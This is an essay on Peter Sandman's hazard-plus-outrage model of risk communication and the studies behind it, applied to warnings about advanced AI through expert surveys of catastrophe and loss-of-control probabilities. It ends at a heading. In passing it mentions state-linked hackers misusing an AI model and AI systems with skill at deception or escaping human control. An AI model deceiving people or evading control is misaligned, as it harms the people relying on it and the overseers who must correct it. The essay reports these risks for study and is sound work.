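# The hazard-plus-outrage model of risk communication applied to warnings about AI

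## What the hazard-plus-outrage model says

The hazard-plus-outrage model is an account of why people fear some small dangers and ignore some large ones, with advice on how to talk to them in either case. Peter Sandman, an American specialist in risk communication (the practice of alerting people to dangers or reassuring them), developed it in the 1980s and summed it up in the formula Risk = Hazard + Outrage. Sandman was a professor at Rutgers University from 1977 to 1995, founded a research programme on environmental communication there, and then became a full-time consultant, according to *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a profile from the American Industrial Hygiene Association.

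In *Responding to Community Outrage*, Sandman (1993) traced the model to a speech he began giving in 1985, called "Apathy Versus Hysteria". In it, he sorted risks into those people underestimate and those they overestimate. By 1987 he had noticed that managers in industry and government cared about a slightly different split, between the risks that worry experts and those that worry everyone else, and he renamed the speech "Hazard Versus Outrage". He gave versions of it about 200 times over the next five years.

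Most of the ideas came from other people's research, as Sandman readily admits. In *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986), a booklet he wrote for the US Environmental Protection Agency before he had settled on his two terms, he credited the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who had spent years studying how people interpret risk. The booklet already lists features, such as unfairness and unfamiliarity, that make a danger seem worse than its death toll would suggest. Sandman's own contribution was to group these features under one name, outrage, and treat it as equal in importance to the experts' measure.

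Risk assessors multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, which for a threat to life gives an expected number of deaths per year. Sandman called this product hazard, and he called everything else people have in mind when they call something risky outrage. He concedes that the word "outrage" is ambiguous, since it covers both the conduct that provokes people and their reaction to it. It is clearer to use "outrage" for the mix of concern, fear and anger that a risk arouses, whatever its actual danger, and "outrage factors" for the features of the risk or its handling that arouse it. Sandman later wrote in a column for AIHA that hazard is how dangerous a risk is and outrage is how upsetting it is.

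The plus sign is a slogan, since deaths per year and indignation have no common unit. For readers with technical training, Sandman offered R = f(H,O) instead, which means only that risk depends in some way on both hazard and outrage. Literal addition would also contradict his own examples. He writes that skiing is extremely hazardous, but because skiers choose it, it arouses no outrage and is "literally not very risky". If risk were a true sum, the hazard alone would make skiing a large risk.

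### Two hazards with the same death toll

Sandman first published the definitions in *Risk Communication*, a two-page article in EPA Journal (1987), along with an example he used for years afterwards. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in a single neighbourhood of 5,000 within ten years. B's expected toll over the decade is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths, or 50 a year, the same as A's. Someone who looks only at expected deaths therefore has no reason to prefer either. Sandman considers A probably acceptable and B certainly unacceptable.

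Sandman surveyed nobody to reach that verdict. He relied on the reader's own reaction, which most readers probably share. A person who tolerates A and refuses B need not have got the arithmetic wrong; they may simply think deaths are worse when they come all at once and destroy a whole community. In the 1993 book, A became solar power, where the hazard is owners falling off their roofs, and B became a nuclear plant, with figures that Sandman admitted making up. The earlier wording is the cleaner test, because a nuclear plant differs from rooftop solar in many ways besides how concentrated its deaths are.

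### How loosely danger and upset go together

Sandman also says that if a long list of hazards is ranked by how many people they kill in a year, and again by how much they upset people, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Squaring the correlation shows that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Sandman (1994), in a one-page handout titled *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, gave the same figure for illness and for damage to ecosystems.

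The figure's origin is hard to establish. Sandman cites no study for it, and he writes in the 1993 book that he would find it extremely difficult to trace its ideas to individual sources. The closest source is *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 study in which the EPA compared the risks it was responsible for by their effects on health, ecosystems, and society and the economy, and by public concern. Sandman reports that the correlations among these measures were very low, but doesn't give them. Any such number also depends heavily on which risks are included. A list of risks that experts and the public already disagree about will almost inevitably produce a low correlation, while a list that runs from paper cuts to nuclear war will produce a higher one. It is safest to treat the 0.2 as a consultant's rule of thumb about environmental and health controversies. Even there, Sandman makes an exception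 for very large hazards. If people are told that a sniper has one chance in three of shooting them today, he says, they will respond to the odds. At one in 3,000, he thinks, outrage decides whether they take the threat seriously.

People know more about what kills them than Sandman's figure of 0.2 might suggest. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described experiments in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They broadly knew which causes were the most and least frequent, but they overestimated rare, dramatic causes and underestimated common, undramatic ones. They also judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many people. The results do not contradict Sandman's figure, because the volunteers were estimating deaths, not reporting how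 upset they felt. If anything, the results support his argument, because people who know roughly what kills them and are upset by something else will not change much when an expert reads them the statistics.

Sandman argues that experts and the public use the word "risk" for different things. Experts respond to hazard, and the public responds to outrage. The 1994 handout lists the explanations for their disagreement that he wanted to replace, each with the policy it leads to. If the public is stupid, officials should protect its health and ignore its opinions. If the public is ignorant, they should explain the data better. If the media or activists have manipulated the public, companies should fight the propaganda battle harder. If the public is right and the experts have been misled or bought off, policy should follow public opinion.

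### The twelve main outrage factors

By 1993 Sandman had counted at least 35 outrage factors in the research literature. His *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) had already cut the list to the dozen he thought dominated most controversies. Each of the twelve runs from an end that people find safe to one they find risky. The examples here are mostly his.

| Seems safer | Seems riskier | Example |
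|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Coerced | Someone who decides to go skiing is on holiday. Someone whom kidnappers strap into skis and push down the same slope is the victim of an assault. |
| Natural | Industrial | Radon, a radioactive gas, worries people less when it seeps out of bedrock than when it comes from a factory's buried waste. |
| Familiar | Exotic | Neighbours live calmly beside a polluted lagoon for years, then take fright when a clean-up crew arrives in protective suits. |
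| Not memorable | Memorable | Television viewers who saw the aftermath of the gas leak at Bhopal, in India, can easily picture a chemical plant going wrong. |
| Not dreaded | Dreaded | Deaths from cancer draw more concern and more regulation than the same number from emphysema. |
| Chronic | Catastrophic | Mile for mile, cars kill more people than planes, but planes kill them in larger groups. |
| Knowable | Unknowable | A reporter at the Three Mile Island nuclear accident found it more frightening than war, because in a war you know that nothing has hit you yet. |
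| Controlled by oneself | Controlled by others | A cook steadies a roast with one hand and carves with the other. When somebody else takes the knife, the hand on the meat pulls back. |
| Fair | Unfair | People beside a factory bear its risks while most of its benefits go to people who live elsewhere. |
| Morally irrelevant | Morally relevant | A sniper who has killed a handful of motorists cannot plead that drunk drivers kill thousands. |
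| Trustworthy sources | Untrustworthy sources | Patients accept the risks of a vaccination because they trust their doctor. Few people trust a chemical company in that way. |
| Responsive process | Unresponsive process | Residents near a refinery can take bad news about its safety, but not the discovery that its managers kept the news from them. |

Ten of the twelve factors describe the risk itself. The other two, trust and responsiveness, describe the people who impose the risk or ask others to put up with it, and those people can change their behaviour even when they cannot change the technology. Sandman distinguishes voluntariness, which is about who makes a decision, from control, which is about who carries it out. A man whose wife sends him to the shop has not chosen the trip, but he has control because he is driving. Sandman says the literature shows that people accept a voluntary risk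 up to a thousand times more readily than a coerced one.

Radon in New Jersey is Sandman's best real case, because much the same radiation produced opposite reactions. State officials estimated that about 30% of homes in the north of the state held enough natural radon to give residents a lifetime lung cancer risk of one to three in 100, though Sandman notes that experts hotly debated the estimate. The officials had trouble persuading people to spend $20 on a test. Elsewhere in the state, builders had put houses on landfill containing radium waste from an old factory that made luminous paint. When the state tried to move some 40,000 barrels of this soil to a disused quarry in the rural town of Vernon, residents pledged to lie down in front of the trucks, although the quarry would have been about as radioactive as the average Vernon basement. Hazard plainly does not explain the difference.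 The radium's industrial origin may explain it, but the state was also imposing the soil on a town that did not want it, and the case cannot separate those two factors.

### Whether outrage is a mistake

Researchers had often treated these features as public misperceptions of risk. Sandman rejected that label from the start. In the EPA Journal article, he wrote that outrage factors "are not distortions in the public's perception of risk" but part of what the word "risk" means. This claim about usage does not by itself show that people are right to care about these factors. For that, he appeals to values. He argues that nobody, including technical experts when they are not at work, wants to live in a world that counts deaths but gives no weight to consent, honesty or a fair division of burdens. A company that forces an incinerator on a town has wronged the town even if the incinerator never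 harms anyone.

He adds that people tend to present such grievances as claims about health risk. Under law and custom, danger to health is the only respectable ground for objecting to the incinerator, so neighbours who are angry about secrecy and unanswered telephone calls argue that it will give their children cancer, and in time they come to believe it. The company replies with emissions data and installs health monitors, but does nothing about the secrecy or the unanswered calls.

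Sandman supports this diagnosis with a thought experiment. A persuasive scientist convinces a calm audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, a notorious industrial pollutant. A second speaker then asks which of the two the EPA should regulate. Sandman is sure that the audience will still choose dioxin, so the preference cannot come from a mistaken belief about the hazard. The argument is good but not conclusive, because people also want to eat broccoli, and that alone would be a reason to leave it unregulated.

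Sandman acknowledges that outrage does harm. It draws attention and money to upsetting but minor risks and away from deadly ones, and in that sense, he writes, the public's focus on outrage kills people. He concludes that experts are usually right about hazard and the public is usually right about outrage.

The second half of that verdict is more convincing for some of the twelve factors than for others. A reasonable person can object to coercion, unfairness and dishonesty even when nobody dies. But Slovic and colleagues treat memorability, the ease of recalling an event, as a source of error. In one of their experiments, 30% of people put odds of more than 50 to 1 on the false statement that homicides outnumber suicides, perhaps because homicides come to mind more easily. Sandman partly concedes the point when he admits that the word "outrage", which he likes because it suggests that the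 emotion is justified, has to stretch to cover familiarity and memorability. His sense of the word includes both anger at a lie and fear caused by a film, though only the person angry at the lie has clearly noticed something wrong.

### Four tasks for four situations

Hazard and outrage vary almost independently, so Sandman plots them on two axes and assigns a different kind of communication to each region of the graph. The column for AIHA describes the regions, and *Risk Communication Formula*, an interview in the trade publication PR News, gives the slogan for each.

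| Hazard | Outrage | Task | Aim | Typical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Precaution advocacy | Alert people who are too little upset about a serious risk | "Watch out!" |
| Low | High | Outrage management | Reassure people who are too upset about a small risk | "Calm down." |
| High | High | Crisis communication | Help people who are rightly upset to cope with a serious risk | "We'll get through this together." |
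| Middling | Middling | Ordinary dialogue, which Sandman calls the "sweet spot" | Discuss a significant but not urgent risk with people who are interested | "And what do you think?" |

When hazard and outrage are both low, there is usually nothing to say, though Sandman advises organisations to keep checking whether either has begun to rise. Where a risk falls on the map depends on the audience and the moment. Managers of a chemical plant may struggle to keep workers worried about dangers they have grown used to, while also facing furious neighbours.

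The slogans make outrage management sound easier than it is. Sandman advises changing what provokes people, for instance by apologising for past misconduct or sharing control, and he warns that no slide show will calm 300 citizens angry enough to fill a school gymnasium. Precaution advocacy is no easier. Sandman thinks apathy, meaning a real absence of concern, is the normal human attitude to most risks, so a communicator who wants people to act on a serious hazard has to make them more upset than they are.

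Sandman (1991) states the rule in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*: risk communicators try to increase outrage when hazard is high and reduce it when hazard is low. His models of success are the campaigns against drunk driving and second-hand smoke. By his account, second-hand smoke made up less than 10% of the hazard of smoking but about 90% of the outrage, and at least 90% of the lives the campaign saved were those of smokers, so anger about the smaller danger reduced the larger one. Sandman counts this as a triumph, and by the number of lives saved it may well be, but it is an odd precedent because the outrage was out of proportion to the hazard it targeted.

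The rule also needs an estimate of the hazard, which the model cannot provide. Sandman says that he is not an expert in risk assessment and that honest people often disagree about whether a situation calls for warning or reassurance. If two communicators accept the model but disagree about how dangerous something is, one will try to raise the audience's outrage and the other will try to lower it. Some people also raise outrage without first estimating the hazard. In a 1995 handout, Sandman remarked that low outrage suits a low hazard unless you are "an activist in need of an issue" or a regulator in need of a victory.

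Applying the model to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence raises two difficult questions. The first is whether advanced AI is a case of high hazard and low outrage, which would make precaution advocacy the right task. The second is whether deliberately raising outrage to match the hazard corrects people's feelings or manipulates them.

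## The evidence that outrage shapes how dangerous a risk seems

In a note on his website, Sandman says his belief that people respond more to outrage than to hazard comes from two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies". Most of those studies appear in one paper, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, which describes three experiments in New Jersey. In each, people read invented newspaper stories about pollution. The researchers varied how the state's environmental agency behaved in the stories while trying to hold the facts about the pollution constant.

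### Three experiments with invented news stories

In the first experiment, 86 suburban adults read two stories at home, one about leaking barrels of chemicals and one about a planned waste incinerator. In one version of each story, the agency's spokesman shared information freely and admitted that there was a small risk. In the other, he withheld facts and suggested that residents were silly to worry. For the barrels story, 85% of those who read about the unhelpful spokesman said they would feel angry, against 43% for the helpful one, but his behavior barely changed how serious they thought the risk was. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 rose from 4.18 to 4.59, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The rise was even smaller for the incinerator story. Readers who distrusted the spokesman saw more risk, with a correlation of about 0.6, but that cannot show whether distrust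 caused the alarm or alarm caused the distrust.

The researchers suspected that readers had gone back through the stories to find the factual sentences, so in the second experiment they had 156 people answer immediately, without looking back. They also made the two versions of the barrels story much more different. In the calm version, the spokesman handed out a list of every chemical on the site. In the other, he refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the townspeople went home furious. Sandman and colleagues found that ratings of seriousness rose from 2.65 for the calm version to 4.96 for the other, and the share of readers who said they would feel frightened rose from about 3% to 40%.

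This is the largest effect in the research and the hardest to interpret. The technical information was not quite identical in the two versions, although the paper describes it that way. One set of residents got a list of chemicals, while the other still did not know what was in the barrels. A reader who suspects that a secretive official is hiding something bad may simply be making a sensible inference. The researchers partly acknowledge this in a note, saying that readers may not have believed the agency's reassurances and that a study with a neutral source would be useful.

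In the third experiment, 595 people read about a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The agency either promised to test nearby wells, which made the neighbours grateful, or told residents to make their own arrangements, which made them angry. Some stories included extra paragraphs of technical detail. Another version described a spill about 100,000 times worse in toxicity, exposure and number of people affected.

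The agency's behaviour had a small effect on perceived risk. On an index of seriousness, importance and worry that runs from 3 to 18, the average rose from 13.42 to 14.18, about a quarter of a standard deviation. By itself, the difference between the two versions accounted for just under 1% of the variation. It did not significantly affect whether people would spend $500 to have their water tested.

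The size of the spill had even less effect than outrage did. Readers of the far worse version rated the situation slightly more serious, but no more important or worrying. Sandman later wrote that outrage affected perceived seriousness more than a difference of five orders of magnitude in actual seriousness did. This ranks the two effects fairly but makes outrage sound stronger than it was, because neither outrage nor spill size changed people's ratings much.

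The extra technical detail had no effect. *Testing the Role of Technical Information*, by Johnson, Sandman and Miller, reported this part of the experiment separately, as a check on the common belief that better information will bring citizens round to the experts' view. The check was weak because readers did not notice the extra paragraphs and rated the longer stories no more detailed than the shorter ones. Yet they thought the stories about the unhelpful agency contained less detail, although the amount was the same. An organisation that behaves badly may therefore face demands for more data even when a lack of data is not the real problem.

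### A follow-up with a trusted expert

Sandman and his collaborators ran a better-designed experiment in 1993 and published it as *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998). They sent a pamphlet to homeowners in two towns in North and South Carolina, and 1,402 replied. Each imagined living on a street where the houses contained extra radiation. A scientist from the local university, not the distrusted state agency, had taken the measurements. Readers trusted her about equally whichever story they read, which largely removes the doubt about the barrels.

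Two of the stories described the same tiny dose, which would give one person in 100,000 lung cancer over a lifetime. In one, the radiation came from natural uranium in the sand used for the foundations, and in the other it came from nuclear waste in sand that someone had illegally used to make the concrete. The researchers added up answers about danger, the chance of cancer, concern and fear to make a scale of perceived threat from 4 to 23. People who read the nuclear waste story scored 2.9 points higher on this scale, and 3.2 points higher on a similar scale of willingness to act by paying for repairs or moving away.

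The strongest support for Sandman's view in his own research comes from a third story, which described natural radon at a dose that would give 40 people in 1,000 lung cancer, a risk 4,000 times greater. When readers saw only the odds, they rated the radon at 13.9 and the nuclear waste at 12.6. The difference was not statistically significant, and readers were equally willing to act on either.

Yet the same experiment suggests that facts still help when people are upset. Some readers also got a chart with a ladder of radiation levels, comparisons with other causes of death, the level at which the EPA advises action, and a red arrow marking their own house. The chart lowered perceived threat by 2.2 points for both tiny doses, so it worked as well on angry readers as on calm ones. It raised perceived threat for the radon, and the gap between radon and nuclear waste grew from 1.3 points to 5.3.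 Telling people that their exposure to nuclear waste was 200 times below the normal background level lowered perceived threat by 1.7 points. Someone warning about advanced AI has no comparable background level to cite and no risk ladder that experts agree on.

The table compares the effect of outrage across the experiments. The last column divides the rise by the length of the scale, which allows a rough comparison of results from different questionnaires.

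| Story | People in the experiment | Perceived risk, low to high outrage | Rise as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels, read at home | 86 | 4.18 to 4.59 | 8% |
| Incinerator, read at home | 86 | 3.19 to 3.44 | 5% |
| Barrels, extreme versions | 156 | 2.65 to 4.96 | 46% |
| Solvent spill | 595 | 13.42 to 14.18 | 5% |
| Radiation in homes, odds only | 1,402 | 9.8 to 12.6 | 15% |

Outrage does make the same danger seem greater, but how much greater depends heavily on how provoking the story is. The researchers suspect that outrage matters more in real disputes, which last for months, than in a few minutes of reading about an imaginary town. That is plausible, but they say they have no findings to support it.

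The experiments also cover only part of the model. The New Jersey stories varied secrecy, rudeness and responsiveness. The nuclear waste story combined an industrial source, a crime and an untrustworthy agency, so we can't tell which of them frightened readers. Sandman and his co-authors wrote in 1993 that researchers still needed experiments to separate the effects of these factors and others, such as dread and coercion. Applying the model to AI means extrapolating from experiments about local contamination.

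### How researchers identified dread and unfamiliarity

The evidence for the other outrage factors comes mainly from surveys. In the late 1970s, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to swimming, for their overall risk and for characteristics such as voluntariness, newness and dread. Slovic reviewed a decade of this work, which became known as the psychometric approach, in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science. By then, the surveys had covered 81 hazards and 18 characteristics.

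The characteristics overlapped a great deal. People who rated a hazard as uncontrollable, for example, also tended to rate it as catastrophic and unfair. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many related ratings, reduced the characteristics mostly to two. The first, which Slovic called "dread risk", combined dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, deadly consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, "unknown risk", combined newness, delayed effects, and dangers that people cannot observe or that science does not understand. Dread risk mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

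Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League members and 0.50 for the students. The League members' and students' correlations are still much higher than the 0.2 that Sandman quotes for hazard and outrage, although these surveys also did not ask how upset people were.

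Sandman and his co-authors pointed out in 1993 that surveys of this kind can't show that dread causes people to see more risk, and that people may judge an item on a list quite differently from a danger in their own town. Group averages can also hide disagreement within the group. Sokolowska and Rey (2025) repeated the 1978 study with a modified list of 24 activities to see whether perceptions had changed over 40 years. They had every participant rate the benefits and risks of all 24 activities so that they could analyse individuals.

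### Feelings as a shortcut

Psychologists have proposed that dreaded things seem dangerous partly because of the affect heuristic, in which people who don't know how risky something is judge the risk by how good or bad they feel about it. If so, the same feeling should push opinions of risk and benefit in opposite directions. Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*. Time pressure, which left people less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. When the researchers gave people information about only one of the two, changes in opinions of one went with opposite changes in opinions of the other, with a correlation of -0.74.

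The second result has held up. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They found correlations of -0.87 and -0.84. These are less impressive than they look, because each was calculated from 12 summary statistics (three technologies, four kinds of information) rather than from individual answers. The shifts in ratings were modest. On a 10-point scale, reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by about 1 point, and reading that it was beneficial lowered its risk rating by about 0.6. Reading that it had few benefits did not make it seem riskier.

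Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original team showed that feelings produce the effect. People might just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Either way, a communicator who praises a technology's benefits can make it seem safer without giving any evidence about its safety.

The evidence for probability neglect is weaker. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, named the idea in a 2002 article, *Probability Neglect*, where he argued that people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little attention to how likely it is. He drew on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a $20 fine, the answers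 were $1 and $18.

In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to get their choice, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a large project to replicate well-known psychology experiments. They found that 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists this failure as the only attempt to replicate the paper.

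The failure does not directly discredit the result about shocks, which is closer to what Sunstein had in mind, since people don't fear a kiss. But evidence from imagined shocks is not very convincing either. In *A shocking experiment*, participants chose among gambles involving real electric shocks, and they weighed the odds much as other people weigh the odds of losing money.

One result of Sandman's 1998 experiment looks like probability neglect. Readers of the nuclear waste story felt just as threatened by cancer odds of one in a million as by odds of one in 100,000, whereas raising the odds from radon tenfold, from 4% to 40%, added 2.3 points to the perceived threat. But the nuclear waste odds were also tiny, and people may find it hard to tell two tiny numbers apart whether or not they are angry. The researchers did not vary the odds in the calm story about the same small dose, so they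 could not tell whether outrage or the smallness of the odds explained the result. On present evidence, communicators should not assume that frightened people ignore odds.

### Objections to the formula

Adding outrage to hazard can count the same thing twice. If outraged people believe the danger is greater, their estimate of the hazard already includes some of their outrage. Sandman can reply that hazard in his formula means the technical estimate, which an official's rudeness does not change. That answers the objection, but it means nobody can measure outrage by asking people how dangerous they think something is. His own team ran into this difficulty with the solvent spill. They had included a question about seriousness to check whether readers noticed the larger hazard, but the answers correlated so closely with worry that the researchers combined the two measures.

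A more damaging objection is that the formula treats the experts' estimate as the true one. This does no harm in the experiments, because the researchers invented the hazard and knew how large it was. In a real dispute, nobody knows the size of the hazard so exactly. Baruch Fischhoff's *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, an appendix to a 1989 report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, rejects the usual contrast between "actual" risks, which experts know, and "perceived" risks, which the public imagines. Experts also have to use judgement, especially where they have little data. Sandman, who leaves the estimate to others, would presumably reply that a communicator has to start somewhere. That is reasonable for radon, where epidemiologists can count cancers. It is much less reasonable for a danger with no record of deaths, because a communicator who trusts an estimate that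 is too low will try to calm people who are right to worry.

Sandman relies on his consulting experience, which is also useful but limited evidence. He has watched real disputes, which experiments with newspaper clippings cannot reproduce. But companies and agencies hire a consultant when people are furious or stubbornly refuse to worry, which may be one reason his correlation of 0.2 is so low. He also cannot know what would have happened if a client had ignored his advice.

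### Error or judgement

Sandman said from the start that many outrage factors are moral judgements, not distortions, though critics still raise this as a complaint. It is harder to know what to make of people who move from a moral judgement to a factual one. A householder has every right to be angry that a builder used nuclear waste in the foundations, but the anger does not make cancer any more likely. The 1998 scale of perceived threat adds the estimated chance of cancer to concern and fear, so it is impossible to tell from the total how many readers made that mistake and how many were just understandably upset.

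In *Probability Neglect* and later in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that public alarm often leads governments to spend heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones. He recommends relying more on cost-benefit analysis and on expert officials who are partly insulated from public panics. He thinks officials should still give fear some weight, because it is itself a harm and can change how people behave, but he does not think it is a good guide to how dangerous a risk is.

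In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic argued that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns missing from a count of deaths. Some of these concerns can even help predict future deaths. Engineers may learn little from a train crash that kills many people, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can be a sign that nobody understands it properly. People who react strongly to such an accident may be responding to what it implies about future accidents.

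In the 2006 essay *Fear of Democracy*, Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and two other colleagues criticized Sunstein directly. They argued that people's fears express their views of how society should work. Egalitarians tend to worry about industrial pollution, for example, while people who prize individual enterprise tend to worry about the regulation that would follow. They concluded that an official who dismisses such fears as errors is overruling citizens' values while claiming only to correct their reasoning. Sunstein answered that much of what Kahan and Slovic call culture is ordinary error that spreads through groups, and that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

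The solvent spill offers modest support for Kahan and Slovic. The best predictor of how risky people found it was whether they held strict views about industry, such as that the public has a right to demand zero pollution. Personal caution, such as avoiding food additives, barely predicted perceived risk, but it did predict whether people would pay to test their own water. It seems that people called the spill serious partly to make a political statement, while their willingness to pay for a test had more to do with protecting themselves. Sunstein could accept all of this and still point out that strict views about industry are not evidence of what is in the water.

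## Estimating how dangerous advanced AI is when experts disagree

To judge whether neighbours are too upset about their water or not upset enough, someone has to test it. There is no simple test for advanced AI. Loss of control has never happened, and well-informed people's estimates of its probability range from near zero to near certainty. A communicator who wants outrage to match hazard needs to know where the published estimates come from and exactly which outcome each one describes.

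### Four hazards under one name

People use "AI risk" for at least four hazards, and each rests on a different kind of evidence.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people every day. Such harms leave records, but the records seldom show how much of the damage AI caused. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022, but that total includes crimes that involved no AI.

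The evidence on misuse consists largely of attempts. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, Veiga (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. A year earlier, hackers who very likely worked for a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic from these cases takes a good deal of extrapolation.

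Economists can measure job losses as they happen, but the argument is mostly about what comes next. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for government action, which employment statistics can't settle.

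There are no recorded cases of loss of control, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how AI systems behave in tests, theoretical arguments about systems more capable than people, and expert judgement. Communicators can't substitute evidence about the other hazards, because even large fraud losses are no reason to think that AI will escape human control.

### What experts say when asked for a number

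The most quoted figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked AI researchers how likely they thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Quoting the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the reported risk. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

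The question had no deadline and combined two outcomes. A researcher who said 5% may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents are more worried than AI researchers as a whole. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser replies that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it, and attributes this partly to an earlier write-up that was too terse.

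*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, but it included an open question about the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but it corrects less than they suggest. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, and another 4% of answers, about keeping AI aligned and under control, were counted separately. The survey also predates the agents that have caused most of the recent alarm.

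Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years, assuming no new safeguards. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale social damage. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death toll. Even with sensible safeguards, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. This may partly be because they were invited to spread their probability over five levels of severity. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the rating scale could move a risk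 across the 10% line.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts a stricter question: how likely is AI to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years? The median expert said 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. The figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. A communicator therefore has to separately forecast how fast AI will improve before choosing one of these numbers.

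Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

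| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey, from Kauk | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm, from dangerous capabilities | Five years | Mean 21.5%; 95% confidence interval for the mean 16.9% to 26.4% |
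| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | Median 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | 22 forecasters and experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% among the worried, 0.12% among sceptics |

The narrow interval in the Delphi row can mislead because it shows only how precisely the study estimates the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates may differ by far more than the width of that interval.

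Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the humans gave. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published expert polls. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

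### The case that the hazard is high

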